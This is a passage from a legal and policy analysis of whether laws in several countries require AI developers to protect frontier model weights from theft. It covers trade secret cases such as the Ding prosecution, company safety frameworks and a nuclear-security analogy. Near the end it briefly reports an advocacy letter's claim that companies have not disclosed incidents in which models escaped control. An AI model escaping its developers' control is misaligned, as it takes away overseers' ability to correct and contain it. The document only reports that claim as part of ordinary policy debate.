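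Many of the code's provisions use "shall", normally a word for obligations, to mark what a company must do to claim that it follows the code. No company has to make that claim. No regulator checks whether companies follow the code, and there is no fine for ignoring it.

In 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a technical specification based on the code, and it later developed the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223. This makes the British principles easier to use in contracts. A bank could require its AI supplier to meet the standard and sue if the supplier did not. But the standard remains voluntary under British law. Meeting it also does not give a company the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would under the EU's AI Act, because ETSI did not write it for that purpose.

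The UK has promoted similar advice abroad. Its National Cyber Security Centre led work on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, first published in 2023, which include protecting models from compromise, threat or loss as part of secure deployment. The NSA and FBI in the United States and the cybersecurity authorities of France and Germany endorsed the guidelines, as did agencies from Japan and South Korea. The UK, Japan and South Korea have therefore all officially advised developers to protect models, although none of their AI laws clearly requires it.

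### What the resilience bill would cover

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend the UK's existing cybersecurity rules for essential services. As introduced, it does not list AI developers as a regulated group. Whether the bill covers a copy of a model's weights depends mostly on where the developer keeps it.

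| Organisation in the UK | Position under the bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| Commercial data centre with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt | Newly covered |
| Company running a data centre of at least 10 megawatts for its own use | Newly covered |
| Medium or large company that manages other businesses' IT systems | Newly covered |
| Cloud provider, unless it is small | Already covered by the 2018 rules |
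| AI developer that rents all its computing | Not covered merely for developing AI |

A covered company must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to its systems. It would have to give initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the rules would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act's percentage is lower, at 3%, so a large cloud company would have a strong reason to comply.

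If a developer rented servers in a data centre near London, the operator would have to protect the building, power and systems it controls, but would not have to stop the developer from giving too many employees permission to copy the weights. If one of those employees sold a copy, the data centre would still have worked as it should, and the developer would have no duty under the bill to report the theft.

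The rules would apply to a developer that built its own 10-megawatt data centre, but they would cover the security of the data centre service and its systems rather than the model itself. A developer might also count as a cloud provider if it sold customers flexible access to shared computing, but it is uncertain whether selling access to a model meets that definition.

The bill would let ministers add further essential activities by regulation. They could try to add frontier AI development by arguing that the economy depends on it. That argument would be easier to make for a model that runs hospital services than for an unreleased model, although losing the unreleased model might be more dangerous.

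Data protection law may fill part of the remaining gap. The UK's data protection regulator has acknowledged that some models may contain personal data. The weights of such a model would need appropriate security, and the company would generally have to report a theft within 72 hours unless the theft was unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This duty would depend on whether the weights contained personal data, such as someone's address, rather than on whether the model could help to design a weapon. A developer that thoroughly removed personal data from its training set might therefore avoid the duty.

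### Why the gaps exist

A shortage of domestic frontier developers explains the gap reasonably well in Japan, where companies have mostly trained much smaller models than the American leaders. It explains less in South Korea. No Korean model had reached the Article 32 threshold when Park wrote, but the legislature imposed safety duties at that threshold anyway, so the shortage cannot explain why it left out theft. The explanation is weakest for the UK, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British ministers may feel less responsible for the company because its parent is American, but a theft from its London office would still happen on British territory.

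There is less evidence that these governments deliberately left the problem to other laws. South Korea's industrial technology law would be a natural choice, but the ministry would first have to add AI models to its list. BSA argues that companies' existing cybersecurity programmes already cover many AI incidents, particularly those involving security flaws or malicious attacks. But BSA represents an industry that wants fewer reporting duties, and its argument doesn't show what Korean legislators intended.

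For Japan and the UK, the best-supported explanation is a general preference for voluntary rules. In a 2023 policy paper quoted by Park, the British government said it would not "assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies". Japan's Act follows a similar approach. Both governments seem to accept that weights need protection, because both have endorsed guidance to that effect. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which the UK and South Korea hosted together, leading developers, including Samsung and Naver, also promised to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The governments evidently thought the subject important enough for a public promise, but have not made it a clear legal duty.

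South Korea's omission may be due more to haste. Park argues that the science ministry put legislative speed ahead of quality, and he blames a drafting error for an overlap between two of the Act's labelling rules. The missing security clause could be another oversight, though he does not say so. The ministry set up a working group in March 2026 to improve the Act, and BSA expects the group to reconsider the compute threshold and who should bear the duties in Article 32. If the group also adopted 김 and 홍's proposal to separate safety from security, South Korea would have an explicit duty to secure frontier models, although the ministry would still have to decide how much security was enough.

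## Trade secret and economic espionage law as an indirect duty

Trade secret law gives companies a reason to protect their model weights but doesn't require them to. Almost every country lets a company sue someone who steals its confidential information, and many also make the theft a crime punishable by prison. In most of these countries, the information counts as a trade secret only if the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that leaves its weights exposed may therefore lose its claim against the thief, but it won't be fined under these laws.

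### The condition in TRIPS and national law

The common source of these laws is Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property. The organisation's 166 members must protect information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and "has been subject to reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret, though TRIPS does not define "reasonable".

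The weights of a closed frontier model easily meet the first two conditions. Whether a company meets the third depends on its security. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a post on the law firm Beck Reed Riden's blog, argues that such weights also fit the American definition, which has much the same three parts.

In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies sue in federal court. A company that wins can recover its losses and the thief's gains, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. It has three years to sue, starting when it discovered the theft or should have done so with reasonable diligence, so a company that monitors its systems badly can lose the right to sue before it learns of the theft.

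The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 repeats the TRIPS condition almost word for word. It covers civil claims and leaves criminal penalties to the member states.

China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects commercial information if its holder took "corresponding" confidentiality measures. The State Administration for Market Regulation's rules, *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), in force since June, define these as measures that suit the secret's nature and commercial value. Examples include confidentiality agreements, tiered permissions, activity logs, encryption and limits on copying. In principle, a frontier model should therefore need much better protection than a customer list. But the rules only encourage companies to protect their secrets, and the fines of up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) apply to whoever takes the secrets.

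Japan protects information that its holder manages as a secret. South Korea has used a similar test since 2019, when it dropped an explicit requirement of "reasonable effort".

### Stealing for a foreign power

Some countries punish theft more severely, or more easily, when a foreign government or company stands to gain.

| Offence | Foreign link that prosecutors must prove | Must the holder have protected the secret? | Maximum prison term |
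|---|---|---|---|
| US economic espionage | The thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents | Yes | 15 years |
| US theft of trade secrets | None | Yes | 10 years |
| China's commercial espionage offence, added in 2021 | The secret was for any organisation or person overseas | Yes, under the usual definition | 5 years, or more in serious cases |
| UK National Security Act 2023 | The thief acted for a foreign power or intended to benefit one | No | 14 years |

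The British offence covers information that someone could reasonably be expected to protect, even if nobody did. A spy who copied badly guarded weights from a London office could still go to prison. This is sensible criminal law, since a careless company's weights are just as dangerous in the wrong hands, but it means the offence gives companies no reason to improve their security. British civil law still requires reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

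American prosecutors can partly avoid the condition too. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), a federal appeals court held that they could charge attempt or conspiracy without proving that the information was a trade secret.

### What courts accept as reasonable

Courts have not required much to show that a company took reasonable measures to protect a secret. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a case over software code in which a federal appeals court found it enough, for the claim to proceed, that the company alleged its employees had signed confidentiality agreements. The court stressed that what is reasonable depends on the secret and its context. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* covers an earlier case over DuPont's technology for making a white pigment. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that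 covers California, held that prosecutors had to prove reasonable measures but did not have to prove that nothing had ever leaked.

Companies and individuals lose trade secret claims when they have done nothing to protect the secret or have disclosed it. EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, reports that a court dismissed one plaintiff's claim over "protocols and frameworks" she had developed with ChatGPT. She had not alleged that she took any measures to protect the material, and she had shared it with OpenAI.

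Chinese courts have treated AI assets similarly. Wu Lili and Zheng Tianyu's *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (2026), an article by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes a case about software that recognises where a child's fingertip is pointing on a page. The developer had spent 17 months on the training code and nearly a million labelled images. Its technology chief left and set up a rival, which offered a working equivalent in less than two months. The Supreme People's Court found that the rival had infringed the developer's trade secrets. The developer's main precautions were confidentiality agreements and permission settings in GitLab, a common tool for storing code.

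In another case that Wu and Zheng describe, a company lost trade secret protection for a set of voice recordings because it had told the public where to download them. It still won under the general ban on unfair competition.

### United States v. Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, tested a frontier developer's security. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes secrets about the data centres where Google trains and runs its models, including the design of its own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but Ding took no model weights.

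According to the indictment, between May 2022 and May 2023 Ding copied text from internal files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. During that year a Beijing start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in Shanghai.

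Prosecutors argued that Google had protected the files reasonably. It had guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors and two-factor login. One system logged certain data transfers, and another raised an alert if an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door elsewhere. Staff signed confidentiality agreements, and only those whose jobs required it were supposed to see the most sensitive information.

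Ding got around much of this with simple tricks. Copying through Notes helped him avoid immediate detection, and while he was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance on three different days. Google noticed an upload he made from China that month and had him sign a statement that he had deleted everything. After learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive, Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of December, 19 months after the first.

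His lawyers told the jury that Google's measures were not reasonable. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that they argued more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, some of which had no confidentiality notice. One lawyer said of the company's labels that "no one seemed to know what the system was."

In January 2026 the jury nevertheless convicted Ding of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell which security measures persuaded this one. But a company can evidently miss a year of uploads by one engineer and still convince a jury that it took reasonable measures. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders like Ding. A court might expect more protection for weights because they are more valuable than most documents. A file of several terabytes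 would also be too large to copy out through a notes application, as Ding did with documents.

In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions, finding that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had later developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). Chhabria had ruled before the trial that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported, but prosecutors still had to prove that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. In the reverse case, China's own offence would have been easier to prove, since any overseas recipient is enough.

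The theft convictions stood, each carrying a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). By comparison, an engineer who pleaded guilty to a single count of stealing missile-detection technology got 46 months (US Department of Justice, *Bay Area Man Sentenced*). Ding is appealing. In October, the State Department sanctioned his company and four Chinese investment entities (VOA Chinese, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

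Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that prosecutors did not charge Google. The Economic Espionage Act would not have let them charge it for poor security. If the defence had won by arguing that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, Ding would have been acquitted and Google would have faced no penalty.

### Cases about models themselves

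No publicly known judgment from 2025 or 2026 concerns the theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest is from a Chinese dispute over a video effect that turns people's faces into manga characters. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) says the developer was presumably Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. A rival launched a very similar effect seven weeks after Douyin did. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the structure and parameters of the two companies' models and found it highly probable that the rival had used Douyin's directly.

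Douyin won under the general ban on unfair competition, which does not require reasonable secrecy measures. The ruling gives Chinese developers a second form of legal protection for their weights but slightly weakens their incentive to secure them, because a company that fails the trade secret test may still have a claim.

China's market regulator has also publicised what it calls the country's first trade secret enforcement case over an industry-specific large model. MLex's *China charts broader trade secret protection for specialized AI models* (2026) reports that the case extended protection beyond source code to other technical information.

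Most American cases have involved employees who change jobs. In August 2025 xAI sued a former researcher, alleging that he had stolen secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI (Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025)). Its separate suit against OpenAI failed in June 2026. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI ever received or used what the employees took, and adds that it would be even harder to show how a stolen file influenced a finished model. Stolen weights should be easier to trace than stolen ideas, since a court can compare the numbers, as the Beijing court did. But the court would first need access to the suspect's model, which a foreign intelligence service would never give.

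### Why the private incentive falls short

Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion in business if its weights were stolen, and cyberattacks and other misuse would cost everyone else $9 billion. The developer can choose among four levels of security. The figures are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Security | Cost | Chance of theft | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total | Everyone's expected loss | Total for everyone |
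|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 | 10% | 100 | 120 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Improved | 60 | 4% | 40 | **100** | 400 | 460 |
| Strong | 200 | 1% | 10 | 210 | 100 | **300** |
| Extreme | 500 | 0.4% | 4 | 504 | 40 | 540 |

The developer does best with improved security, but society does best with strong security. Moving from improved to strong security costs $140 million a year and lowers the chance of theft by three percentage points. This reduces the developer's expected losses by only $30 million, but everyone else's by $270 million. The developer would pay for strong security out of self-interest only if a theft cost it more than about $4.7 billion.

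Trade secret law changes this very little. Suppose a company with reasonable security can recover $100 million on average after a theft, allowing for thieves who are unknown, bankrupt or abroad. If courts consider improved security reasonable, the law makes that option $4 million a year cheaper and gives the company another reason to go beyond basic security. But it also slightly weakens the case for moving to strong security, because a company that would be partly compensated for a theft saves only $27 million by doing so.

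A stricter court would not help much. If only strong security counted as reasonable, adopting it would save the developer $1 million a year, compared with an extra total cost of $110 million. The legal claim would have to be worth over $11 billion, eleven times the loss it was compensating, for strong security to be cheaper. A law would work if it made the developer expect to pay more than $110 million a year in fines for weaker security, because a fine does not depend on the developer's own losses.

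Real companies may have more to lose than this. Beck Reed Riden cites a reported development cost of more than $2 billion for GPT-5, and a theft could also drive away customers and investors. A developer whose entire value rests on one model might choose strong security without any law. But the company keeps its own copy after a theft, so it doesn't lose the whole development cost. Its loss also depends on the thief. A rival that sells the stolen model takes customers, but the developer may lose almost nothing if an intelligence service quietly uses the model to attack foreign hospitals, so the private incentive is weakest for some of the most dangerous thefts.

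### Whether this law is already enough

Unlike the newer AI statutes, trade secret law has a long record of use in most of the world. US federal courts received more than 1,500 trade secret cases in 2025, the most on record, according to ALTO Litigation's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*. Foreign companies can also win such cases in China. China IP Law Update describes one in which the Supreme People's Court upheld an award of 1.8 million yuan to a New Zealand diagnostics company after a former employee took its process to a business in Wuhan. In another case, the same court ordered a group of former employees and their companies to pay 166 million yuan (about $23 million) for taking compressor designs.

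The law also affects how companies behave, because confidentiality agreements, restricted access and activity logs both help prevent theft and provide the evidence a company's lawyers will need in court. Even a company that ignored AI regulation entirely would probably have some of these measures. In 2024 Shanghai's market regulator published a guide for AI companies that covers staff, technical protections and international cooperation, and warns of the legal consequences of failing to protect their secrets.

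But the number of lawsuits is poor evidence of good security. It covers every industry and counts only alleged thefts that a company discovered and could attribute to someone it could sue. A typical defendant is an employee who left for a rival or founded one. Even employees can be hard to stop. In another recent prosecution involving Google's secrets, the defendants allegedly photographed screens to avoid detection (US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged*). State hackers working from abroad are far less likely to appear in court.

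The victim may also not want to sue, because the defence will examine its security in detail, as Ding's lawyers did with Google's, and customers may learn of a theft that no law required the company to disclose. A developer that wants to avoid embarrassment can stay quiet, and then neither the courts nor the people at risk will find out about the theft.

If a thief posts the weights online, they may lose trade secret protection. Under China's 2026 rules, the test is whether information was publicly known at the time of the alleged infringement, and information already on public media counts as known. The developer could still pursue the thief, but it might have no trade secret claim against people who downloaded the file months later.

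## Security standards written by companies and by governments

After a theft of weights, the developer will want to show that it took proper care, and the state supervising it may need to show that it did too. A company that wrote its own security plan can prove that it followed the plan, but judging whether the plan was good enough requires an outside standard. California, New York and Illinois mostly enforce the company's own plan, whereas US nuclear regulators define the kind of attacker that a power plant must withstand.

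### What five developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company plans to keep protections at least as strong as "ASL-3", a package of safeguards it first applied in May 2025. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but says it cannot commit to this alone. It does promise to research ways to stop "the world's best-resourced attackers".

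Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links security levels to dangerous capabilities. For a model that greatly helps people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, Google recommends "Security level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 once a model has substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 once a model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI.

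Google concedes that foreign states might want a model that is very good at hacking. It still recommends only level 2+ security for such a model because it expects defenders to adapt after a theft and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. Defenders may adapt over a year or two, but that would not help a hospital that the thief attacked in the first week.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under California's law and the public summary of its EU framework. It covers encryption, logging, staff screening and audits, but doesn't identify any outside attacker or require stronger security for more capable models. The company's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* does set stricter requirements for more capable models. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a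 "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, two executives assign each model a risk level, which determines the security it needs before deployment. Meta may also publish a model's weights, and *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the same standards apply to open and closed releases. xAI (2026) promises to keep a written Security Goal that covers state-sponsored attackers as well as criminals and insiders. It is the only one of the five to list foreign states among the attackers its present defences should stop, but it doesn't specify how determined a state operation they should withstand.

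| Developer | Attackers in its commitments | What calls for stronger security | Checks on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mainly non-state attackers, through ASL-3 | Dangerous capabilities, but SL4 is only a recommendation | Outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures |
| Google | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at level 2+; stronger attackers above that | Dangerous capabilities | Penetration tests and other assessments, not necessarily by outsiders |
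| OpenAI | Insiders; no specific outside attacker | Dangerous capabilities, but only in the voluntary framework | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits |
| Meta | "External or internal threats" | The risk level that executives assign | A public overview of weight security in its reports on new models |
| xAI | Non-state groups, insiders and states | Yearly review of the Security Goal | SOC 2 evaluations |

The audits in the last column are independent but narrow in scope. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accountant tests whether controls that the company selected worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a sound system for managing security. A company could pass both without anyone assessing whether a criminal syndicate could steal its weights. Anthropic's yearly review doesn't assess this either, since it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

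### Promises that companies have changed

In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework with an unusually bold claim. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI as saying that its security standards were "sufficient to prevent" a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. The claim would have been false if a criminal gang had stolen the weights.

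By June 2026 xAI said only that it had "appropriate" standards based on NIST 800-171, a US government list of controls for protecting sensitive information. That statement could still be true after a theft. The newer framework is better in one respect, because the Security Goal covers stronger attackers. But xAI doesn't promise to publish the goal, so outsiders may be unable to check whether the defences meet it.

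Anthropic has narrowed its commitments twice. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under ASL-3, it changed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, including some employees with access to the systems that process weights. The timing looks bad, but an honest statement that some employees could steal the weights is more useful to a regulator than a promise the company could not keep.

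The second change came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic now says that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. This argument is weaker for weight security than for a pause in development, because a company can often improve its security without stopping work, but it is stronger for SL4 and SL5, which could slow research considerably.

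*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Google has loosened its security commitments in one respect and tightened them in another. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or adopt additional protocols, if a model approached a dangerous capability before its security was ready. The 2026 version lets development continue if Google judges the existing security adequate. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the same version with raising the security level for misuse risks to 2+, but criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

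Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

### Why an ambitious promise can be riskier

California's law gives companies a reason to be vague, because each precise promise adds to the risk of breaking one. Suppose a developer makes ten precise security promises, each with an independent 5% chance of a lapse in any year. It has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one that year. California's Attorney General would find it much easier to sue this developer than one that promised only "appropriate access controls", even though the first may have much better security.

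A framework's wording can leave room for dispute over whether a company has followed it. OpenAI's legal framework lists "multi-party approval" as an example of the access controls that protect its weights. If OpenAI stopped requiring this approval, the Attorney General could say it had broken its framework. OpenAI could reply that it had promised access controls and gave multi-party approval only as an example.

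Companies also keep their more ambitious policies outside the documents that the law enforces. Anthropic deals with laws like SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI wrote its Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps practices that go further in its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies say they separate the documents because the laws define catastrophic risk differently from their own policies. But the separation also means that a company can break its voluntary policy without breaching its legal framework.

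California's ban on false statements reduces this problem a little, because it also covers materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could be liable for lying about its security in a voluntary policy, but probably not for making an honest promise and later abandoning it.

The size of this effect is uncertain, because a $1 million fine is small for these companies and customers may reward a detailed framework. Legislators could also reduce the incentive to be vague by lowering the penalty when a company finds, reports and fixes its own lapse. Anthropic already tries something similar by publishing a roadmap of security goals that are "not hard commitments" and grading its own progress. But only a minimum standard can address the problem of a company that deliberately promises very little.

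### Common practice and The T.J. Hooper

A court or regulator could look to other developers' practices for a minimum standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with frontier AI safety policies and includes weight security among the policies' common elements. This is decent evidence that serious developers consider it normal to protect weights, but it doesn't show that their usual level of protection is enough.

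An American court explained the difference in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather warnings that could have led them to shelter. Only one towing company regularly supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner of the two tugs could say it had done what most of the industry did.

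The federal appeals court in New York still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

Under Google's framework, the company can judge a model's security adequate even if it falls short of the recommended level, provided it matches or exceeds the security of similar models elsewhere. This is partly reasonable, because a thief who wants a certain capability will probably steal the least protected model that has it, so extra security at one company achieves little. But if every developer uses the same test, they can all keep their security low while each correctly claims to be no worse than the others.

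*The T.J. Hooper* is a much stronger argument for requiring some security measures than others. The radio in that case was cheap and already worked, and multifactor login and two-person approval already work too. A court could reasonably expect a frontier developer to use them even if its competitors had not. It could hardly expect a developer to meet SL5, which no company has achieved.

For the measures in between, Hand later suggested in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) that a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. In the invented example used for trade secrets, moving from improved to strong security cost the developer about half of what it saved other people. A developer that stopped at improved security would therefore fail this test, even if all its rivals had stopped there too. A court would struggle to apply the test, because nobody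 knows how much a given control reduces the chance of a theft. Both cases also concerned tugs and barges, and neither establishes that a foreign hospital could sue an AI company.

### The nuclear rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines in advance the attacks that a nuclear power plant must be able to withstand, in what it calls the "design basis threat". The version it adopted in 2007 describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps details such as the number of attackers secret, but plant operators know what they must prepare for.

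A separate rule from 2009 requires "high assurance" that a plant's computers are safe from cyberattacks up to the level of the design basis threat. It covers systems for safety, security and emergency response, as well as supporting equipment whose failure could affect them. The operator must limit access, build several layers of defence, and be able to detect and recover from attacks.

The operator still writes its own cybersecurity plan, but the commission has to approve it, and the approved plan then becomes binding. This is the main difference from California, where a weak plan can take effect without government approval. The commission also publishes guidance on acceptable methods, and operators can propose others. Under a 2005 law, it must stage mock armed attacks at each plant at least once every three years to test whether the defences work.

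Much of this could apply to model weights. A public authority could define the attacker that developers must defend against, approve each developer's plan and hire skilled hackers to attempt a theft. It could publish a general description of the attacker and give developers the sensitive details privately. After a real theft, investigators could compare the thief with the attacker described in the rule. A company that lost its weights to an ordinary criminal gang would struggle to claim it had been diligent, while one that lost them to an attacker far more capable than the rule described would have a good defence.

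The technical measures would carry over less well. The commission's guidance favours one-way connections that let data leave a plant's critical systems but let nothing in. A developer must let customers' questions in and the model's answers out while keeping the weights inside, so it can't block all traffic in one direction. It also changes its models and software far more often than a plant changes its reactor.

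Nuclear material is easier to keep track of than model weights. An operator can discover that some is missing by counting and weighing it, but copying a file leaves the original in place. A mock theft of weights would also test only the routes that the testers tried, so passing it would not show that other routes are secure.

The nuclear rules also exempt reactor operators from building defences against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, which the armed forces are supposed to handle. This exemption would be awkward for AI, because foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves of weights and no army can guard a data centre against a quiet intrusion. An AI rule would have to specify which operations by foreign governments a company must stop by itself and where it can expect help from its own government.

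Governments can lower their standards just as companies can. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations, including reactor security requirements, to remove burdens he considered unnecessary. But a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed change and consider comments before adopting it, whereas Anthropic's board can approve a new policy that takes effect the day the company publishes it.

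### Who should write the standard

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they also call for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to set minimum standards that states can exceed. They argue that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of models, and that the public cannot tell whether companies follow their own commitments.

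The letter doesn't mention model weights, and most of its evidence concerns models that escaped control rather than theft. But its argument about visibility applies at least as well to weight security, where outsiders can see even less.

Some evidence supports the American Enterprise Institute's argument that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while nuclear plants took until about the end of 2017 to finish carrying out the 2009 cybersecurity rule. An AI rule that took that long to carry out would be obsolete long before companies had complied with it.

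Fast AI progress is a stronger reason to avoid writing specific security methods into a rule than to avoid specifying which attackers a developer must stop. A rule that required a particular encryption chip could soon be out of date, while one that required a developer to stop a bribed engineer would last much longer, because bribery doesn't change much from one model to the next. But hacking methods change quickly now that AI can find software flaws, so an authority would need to review its description of outside attackers perhaps once a year.

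The companies' own policies contain one of the better arguments for a government standard. Google says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them. Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers' safety arguments were adequate, and it wants countries to harmonise their rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. If a company really holds back on security because its competitors might not follow, a law that binds them all would remove that reason. Large developers may also hope to influence the standard, and could end up with one they already meet.

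The EU's code of practice is a workable compromise between the two approaches because its objectives stay fixed while companies can change their methods as the technology changes. Its weakness is that someone with enough expertise has to judge whether a new method is as good as the listed one.

Audits can supply some of that expertise, but only if auditors are asked to assess the right thing. Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. A legislature could also require the auditor to judge whether the attackers in a government-defined threat could probably steal the weights. The auditor would then have to test the defences, and a company could no longer pass just by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

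ARI suggests that agencies base standards on the best practices that emerge from companies' commitments. This would quickly set a first minimum, and several developers already promise encryption, limited access and protection against insiders. If agencies stopped there, they would repeat the tug owner's mistake of treating common practice as sufficient.

A state that adopted a minimum near SL3 could defend that choice fairly well, because most of the required measures are already available. After a theft, it could also show other governments what it had required, why it had chosen that level of attacker to defend against, and how it had checked compliance. A state that enforced only companies' own plans could show that it had punished broken promises, but it would struggle to explain to other governments why it had accepted a plan that any competent thief could easily defeat.

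## One weight theft under each body of law

Suppose a privately owned California company with $2 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has not released this model, but it sells an earlier version in the European Union. An employee copies the new model's weights and sends them to a server abroad, and the company finds out on 5 December 2026. Nobody has been harmed so far.

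The company is well within the scope of the main AI laws. Its training run used three times California's compute threshold and thirty times the EU's, and its revenue is four times the threshold for a "large" developer under California law.

### The laws in force that day

The table assumes that the company does business only in the United States and the EU, so the laws of China, South Korea, Japan and the UK impose no duty on it.

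| Law | Duty to prevent the theft | What would show a breach | Whom the company must tell | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably yes | Inadequate protection, through intent or negligence | The AI Office within five days, if the company signed the code | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $60 million |
| California's SB 53 | Only to follow its own published plan | A promised control that was missing or switched off | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
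| US export controls | None | Knowledge that the employee would send the weights abroad | Nobody | Criminal and civil penalties, but not for an unwitting victim |
| US trade secret law | None | Not applicable, though weak security can defeat the company's claim | Nobody | None for the company; 10 years in prison for the employee, or 15 for economic espionage |

Whether EU law covers this theft may depend on how the company made the new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the Act, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). That run is the long first stage in which a model learns from most of its data. Anything the same company later develops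 from it counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If the new version is the old one with further training, the employee has stolen a later form of a model already on the European market, and the company could hardly rely on the Act's exclusion for research models that are not yet on sale.

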